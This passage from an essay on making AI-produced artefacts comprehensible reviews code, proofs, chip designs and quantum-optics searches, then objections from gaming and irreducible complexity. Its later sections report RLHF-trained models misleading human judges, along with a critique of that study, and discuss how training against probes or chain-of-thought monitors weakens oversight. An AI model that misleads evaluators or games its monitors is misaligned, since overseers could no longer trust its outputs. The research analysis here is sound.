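*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) finds pieces of code that recur in many solutions and turns them into functions when this makes the whole collection shorter. A language model then gives each function a name and a description. Grand and colleagues found that these descriptions improved the system's performance, because they helped the language model that wrote new programs use the functions more effectively. It may therefore sometimes be possible to make code readable without losing performance. But the result doesn't show how much the names would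 help a human engineer.

### Proofs

Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof is valid. Developers can train a language model to prove theorems by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts a proof, but the reward is the same however long or roundabout the proof is. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a second model to shorten proofs. The model proposes a shorter version, Lean checks it, and the process repeats. This method cut the length of machine-written proofs by 87% on a collection of school competition problems and by 57% on harder university ones. Lean also took less time to check the shorter proofs.

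None of these figures measures whether people find the proofs easier to understand. Removing a detour almost certainly helps, since the reader has less to follow and loses nothing. But Lean also has commands that search for a proof automatically, and one such command can replace a dozen steps of argument. This makes the proof much shorter, but the reader sees only that the computer found a proof, not the steps it used.

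*ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2024) treats length and readability as separate goals. It measures readability as the share of steps that explicitly state an intermediate result, so a 12-step proof with three such statements scores 25%. Replacing the whole proof with a single automatic command cuts the length by more than 90% but reduces the readability score to zero, so penalising length alone would favour the single command even though it explains none of the reasoning.

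The share of stated results is only a proxy for comprehensibility. In Lage and colleagues' experiments with rules about aliens, named concepts slowed readers down. Intermediate results in a proof may likewise help readers who recognise them and slow down those who don't. A better test would be to have mathematicians find the step that fails without a given assumption, or prove a similar theorem afterwards. Repeating this for every candidate would take a lot of work, but researchers could use it to find out which proxy is worth optimising.

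### Chips and optical experiments

Thompson's circuit was an early example of a physical design that worked for reasons nobody could fully explain, and engineers now produce such designs on purpose. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for metal patterns that guide signals on wireless chips. Human designers usually combine shapes whose behaviour they know, but this search can fill in or leave out each square of a grid. Even a 20 × 20 grid has about 10¹²⁰ possible patterns, and simulating the electromagnetic field for each candidate is slow, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the result of the simulation.

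The patterns of metal squares look random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said that people can't really understand them but that they can work better than conventional designs. He also said that human designers still have to correct some of the program's mistakes. The objective didn't favour patterns that an engineer could divide into parts. A single square also has no nameable function, because its effect depends on the metal around it. A penalty on the number of squares would save metal but probably wouldn't make the pattern easier to explain.

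Physicists who search for optical experiments have a more useful set of parts. *Conceptual Understanding through Efficient Automated Design of Quantum Optical Experiments* (Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues, 2021) represents an experiment as a graph. Each point is a path that leads to a detector, and each line is a source that can send one photon down each of the two paths it connects. A set of lines that touches every point exactly once is one way for all the detectors to register a photon at the same time. The experiment's quantum state combines all these ways.

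Suppose the goal is a state of four photons that are either all 0 or all 1. Each photon is drawn as a point, and a line joins two photons to form a pair. There are six possible pairs, and each photon in a pair can be 0 or 1, so each pair has four possible lines, or 24 in total. The search starts with all 24 and adjusts their strengths to get as close as possible to the desired state. It then removes lines one at a time and readjusts the rest, as long as the result stays good enough. Four lines are sufficient, and they form a square in which two opposite sides produce only 0s and the other two produce only 1s.

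A physicist can check this by hand, since there are only two ways to cover all four corners with sides of the square. She can also reuse the idea to add a third value, 2, by placing suitable sources on the two diagonals, which are a third way to cover the corners. And she can see why this construction can't include a fourth value, since there are only three ways to pair off four corners.

The number of lines is a good proxy here because each line corresponds to a device and has a simple meaning. Krenn's group has since gone further in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (Arlt, Duan and colleagues, 2024), training a language model to write a short program that generates the right experiment for any size in a family. A physicist who reads the program can see what the experiments have in common and can build a larger one without another search. In both projects, however,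 experts in the field drew the lessons from the designs, and it is unclear how well other physicists would do.

### Redesigns that small steps can't reach

A search may fail to find a readable artefact even when the objective rewards readability. Many searches make one small change at a time and keep it only if the score improves. Such a search will never reach a much clearer artefact if every route to it first makes the score worse.

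Suppose a program has 300 lines and contains the same calculation in three places. The search penalizes every line and tries one edit at a time. A programmer would write the calculation once as a shared function, which adds 20 lines, and then replace each copy with a call to it, which removes 15 lines each time. The length would go from 300 to 320, then to 305, 290 and 275. But the search rejects the first edit because it makes the program longer, so all three copies remain. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it would also increase the penalty for the 20 added lines.

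The argument applies to real searches. Dragan and Srinivasa found that their method can reach different final paths from different starting paths, and that starting from the most efficient path may not lead to the most legible one. Greedy decision-tree programs miss better trees for a similar reason.

Many searches may still reach clear designs because they aren't limited to small improving steps. The algorithm of Hu and colleagues can prove that no tree has a better score. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can replace a whole function at once, so a language model could make all four edits to the 300-line program in a single step. Krenn and colleagues start with every possible line and remove the unnecessary ones, so they don't have to build up a good design piece by piece. Other programs temporarily accept a worse candidate or keep a varied population. These methods take more computation, and most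 can't guarantee finding the clearest design. A designer can at least run the search from several starting points and check whether the results are equally readable.

Designers can also change the problem the artefact must solve. A program that collects data from websites needs complicated code to interpret pages laid out for people. If the website's owner offers an interface for programs, a few readable lines are enough. No search over the original code could have found that solution, because it required a change to the website. Sreedharan and colleagues likewise discuss altering a robot's environment to make its behaviour easier to understand. In the two-cup example, the robot needs an exaggerated path because the cups are so close together. If someone moves them further apart, people can tell much earlier where a straight path leads.

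## Arguments against the objective from gaming and from irreducible complexity

Every method described so far assumes that people understand an artefact better when its comprehensibility score is higher, and that there is an accurate artefact they could understand. Critics dispute both assumptions. If scores can rise without people understanding more, a search may produce artefacts that seem clear but mislead their readers. If some tasks have no accurate solution that people can understand, adding comprehensibility to the objective will only lower accuracy on them.

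### Scoring well without being understood

The argument from gaming has three premises:

1. A search responds only to a measure of understanding, such as a leaf count, a quiz score or a reader's approval.
2. Some artefacts score well on the measure even though people don't understand them.
3. The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to find such artefacts, and it keeps them if they outscore the honest ones.

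A strong enough search may therefore return something that only looks comprehensible. Suppose a bank scores descriptions of loan models with a quiz, and no honest description scores above 90. One candidate in 100,000 scores 100 because its text happens to contain the quiz answers. A search that tries 20 candidates has a 0.02% chance of finding one of these, but a search that tries a million will almost certainly find one and rank it above every honest description.

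This pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Singh and colleagues found quiz answers in some of their printed descriptions, and Dragan and Srinivasa's score for robot paths kept rising after real observers had become confused. The result can be worse than an opaque model, because a loan officer who wrongly thinks she understands a network probably won't ask for a second opinion, as she might if she knew she couldn't follow it.

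### Persuasion in studies with people

Lipton warned in 2016 that explanations tuned to please people may mislead them. Explanations can also mislead without such tuning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran user studies on three data sets in which people did a task with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People and the system together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

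Acceptance, the number of recommendations people follow, would be a poor score for a search, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system gives advice on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 75. Without explanations, people follow 69 of the right recommendations and 15 of the wrong ones. They also decide correctly when they reject the other ten wrong ones, so they make 79 correct decisions. With explanations, they follow 73 right recommendations and 19 wrong ones and reject the other six wrong ones, which again gives 79 correct decisions. Acceptance rises from 84 to 92, so a search that rewarded it would favour the explanations even though people made no more correct decisions with them.

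*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when training rewards human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to get high predicted ratings.

The researchers used two tasks. In one, a language model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. They tried two reward models here, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and its reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

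Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The readers could consult the story, and the students could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs people accepted, before and after |
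|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| General preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students relied more on their own tests, which these programs could often pass. The programming result is a warning about using approval as a score. Because readability was not part of the reward, the result also suggests that people are easier to fool when a search ignores it.

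However, the study has serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the training program cut the stories so short that another language model judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the stories. A model trained this way could not learn to answer correctly, and in repeat runs it gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

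Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model but gave both models the full stories. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. That pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text.

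They did not rerun the other two experiments or the tests with people, and they accept that training on approval can create incentives to mislead. They point out that the training for the programs cut off about a third of the prompts and limited outputs to 384 tokens. The output limit may have encouraged dense code, which could explain some of the loss of readability.

The readers in the original study had the full stories, and they still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. So the study shows that text optimised for a judge who can't check the facts may also fool people who can, at least when they have only three minutes. It is weak evidence that ordinary training on approval does this, because in the corrected run, where the reward model could compare each argument with the story, the language model raised its reward by being right more often. Similarly, when Wen and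 colleagues trained directly on correctness, their models misled people far less often. The danger therefore depends on how much the scorer can check, as well as on how hard the search optimises.

### Training on interpretability signals

Researchers learn how a model works from signals such as a probe's output on its activations or a monitor's output on its written reasoning. Adding such a signal to the training objective may improve the model but make the signal less trustworthy.

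Suppose a bank thinks there is a 50% chance that its network relies on applicants' age. A probe gives a clean result for 95% of networks that don't rely on age and 10% of networks that do, so a clean result raises the bank's confidence that its network doesn't rely on age to 90%. Now suppose the bank adds the probe to the training objective. Of the networks trained this way, 80% don't rely on age, but the probe gives a clean result for 98% of those and 80% of the others. A clean result now raises the bank's confidence only from 80% to 83%, so the bank is less sure about a network that passes than it was before, even though fewer networks rely on age.

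Those who would keep such signals out of training want to preserve them as evidence. OpenAI recommends this for written reasoning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, which gives guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include a rule that automated graders, which score a model's work, should not be able to see its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. The guidelines also recommend penalising models that exploit their test environments. A developer who followed both recommendations would train on what a model does and leave its reasoning for monitors to read.

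OpenAI previously let graders see models' reasoning by accident in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how useful the reasoning was to monitors, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Training against a monitor of reasoning can still make that reasoning less informative, and OpenAI expects it to do so under enough pressure.

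Some methods described earlier do train on signals about a model's workings. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling's internal variables to match named concepts, and Wu and colleagues penalised networks that only a large decision tree could imitate. The case for this is that it gives developers a direct way to produce understandable structure. They can also keep a separate check, such as a test for concept leakage, out of training.

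A separate check helps only if it doesn't share the training signal's weaknesses. A probe may also fail on an ordinary model after doing well on an artificial one. Wen and colleagues tested a type of probe that had achieved an AUC of 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code on cue, but it did little better than chance on the model from their own programming experiment.

Even choosing among finished networks makes a signal somewhat less informative. Suppose every network the bank trains relies on age, and the probe has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing each one. If the bank retrains until a network passes, it has a 57% chance of getting a pass within eight attempts. The bank should therefore record how many networks failed before one passed, as well as the final result.

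Whether training on a signal is safe thus depends largely on what else the developer can measure. A bank can train on a probe for age with little risk if it can still change an applicant's age and see whether the decision changes. A model's written reasoning may be the most informative check on its plans or intentions, so the case for keeping that reasoning out of training is stronger.

### Making the measure harder to game

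Developers can look for ways to game a measure before relying on it. Kirchner and colleagues did this for written solutions by training a sneaky prover. A bank could do it for the loan officers' quiz by paying a team to build the most harmful decision tree that officers could still answer 18 out of 20 questions about. If the team succeeds with a postcode rule that the quiz doesn't cover, the bank can add questions about postcodes. This improves the quiz, but a search much stronger than the team may still find a trick the team missed.

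New tests with people can catch some of those tricks, but the tests need to include errors the experimenters already know about. Wen and colleagues could measure misplaced trust only because they knew the right answers, and they warn that developers who spot-check outputs can also be misled. If officers catch 300 out of 300 planted errors, the bank can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of errors of that kind, but they may miss many errors of other kinds. The bank also needs fresh questions each time it changes the search in response to a failed test, because otherwise the test gradually becomes part of the objective.

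Designers can also replace the score with a structural constraint. If every decision tree must have at most 20 leaves, the search gains nothing by making a tree look clearer. The tree is also its own explanation, so the two can't differ, which avoids Flint's worry that a search over stories has no way to check whether they are true. But the search can still return any tree the constraint allows, including a seven-leaf tree that uses postcode as a stand-in for race.

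The argument from gaming would be much weaker if researchers ran progressively stronger searches against the same measure and new readers caught more planted errors each time. Kirchner and colleagues' main study offers limited evidence of this, since people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately in later rounds. The argument would be stronger if scores rose while readers caught fewer errors, even though the scorer had all the information needed to tell correct from incorrect. Repeating the human tests on the corrected version of Wen and colleagues' experiment would test this directly.

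### Tasks that may have no readable solution

Even a perfect measure of understanding would not help if every accurate solution were too complicated for people. Counting shows that such problems exist. Twenty yes-or-no inputs give 1,048,576 possible cases. A rule can answer yes or no in each case, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. A page of 3,000 characters, at 7 bits each, can describe at most 2^21,000 of them. Nearly all the rules therefore have no one-page description, whatever notation the writer chooses.

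However, a search couldn't learn most of these rules from examples either, because their answers in past cases don't help predict their answers in new ones. The argument matters for tasks that have enough pattern for a network to learn but too much detail for a person to follow.

The forum essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* argues that intelligent algorithms may start out short but tend to become very complicated as they approach the best possible performance. For example, the procedure for training a transformer is fairly simple, but the trained network is not. The essay presents this argument as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, proved that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. The essay also compares understanding to compression. Fully compressed text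 looks like random noise, so very efficient knowledge might look like noise to a person.

The essay also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that for some problems, any program can be replaced by a faster one. One commenter objected that the faster programs work by storing answers that no program could compute. If so, the theorem has little bearing on practical systems, and Legg's result better supports the essay's claim.

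Another commenter traced the problem to the complexity of the world. A capable system has to know a vast number of facts like "tyres are usually black", and code that included them all would be enormous. Programmers could instead write a short program that learned the facts, but then people might understand the program without understanding what it had learned, as is already the case with language models.

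The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that advanced AI systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations.

Understanding the training procedure, which Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, might not show what a particular network has learned, even if that understanding is complete. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a single best solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

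If the argument is right, designers who insist on comprehensibility will sometimes have to accept worse results. Lipton points out that some objections to black boxes would seem to rule out any system that could match or surpass people at complex tasks. In medicine, for example, he says that transparent models may win doctors' trust in the short term but conflict with the longer-term aim of improving health care. If a readable model makes two more mistaken diagnoses per hundred patients, the benefits of being able to read it have to outweigh the harm from those errors.

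### Parts, layers and trained readers

A large solution can still be comprehensible if people can divide it into parts. An encyclopaedia contains more than anyone can remember, but a reader can understand one article without the rest. A person could likewise check each of the facts about tyres separately. Interactions between parts are harder to understand. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. If each part interacts with only three others, a reader has 150 connections to follow. A search can reward solutions whose parts have few interactions, but nobody has shown that every useful task allows such a solution.

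Layers of abstraction reduce the reading further. If each description covers ten components of the layer below, five layers cover 100,000 components, and someone who follows a single path reads at most 50 descriptions. But the descriptions have to be very reliable. If a conclusion depends on 50 of them and each is independently right 99% of the time, all 50 will be right only about 61% of the time. If each is right 99.9% of the time, this rises to about 95%.

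Another reply is that people can learn to follow solutions that once baffled them, as Go players did with AlphaGo's move 37. But such learning helps little when people need to check a decision within seconds, and if developers keep replacing solutions, each one may go out of use before people have learned to follow it.

People can sometimes understand one important property of a system without understanding the rest. In a loan network, a designer can require that no weight on any path from income to the approval score is negative, and that no unit's output falls when its input rises. A higher income can then never turn an approval into a refusal, however many weights the network has. The regulator who wanted to know this can follow the reason in a minute. A commenter on the forum essay similarly said that a well-understood design might block particular kinds of failure, but added that a safe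 system has to block all of them.

The case for irreducible complexity would weaken if researchers found readable solutions that matched the best networks on tasks such as recognising images or writing text, and if specified readers could pass tests on those solutions. A failed search is only weak evidence for irreducible complexity, because the search may have lacked computation or the right building blocks. For example, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, but this may reflect the limits of their method. An accuracy gap between readable solutions and the best networks would be stronger evidence if it persisted as search methods, descriptions and readers' training all improved. A proof that every accurate solution to a particular task exceeds a certain size would be stronger still, provided that the solutions also couldn't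 be divided into parts that people could understand separately.
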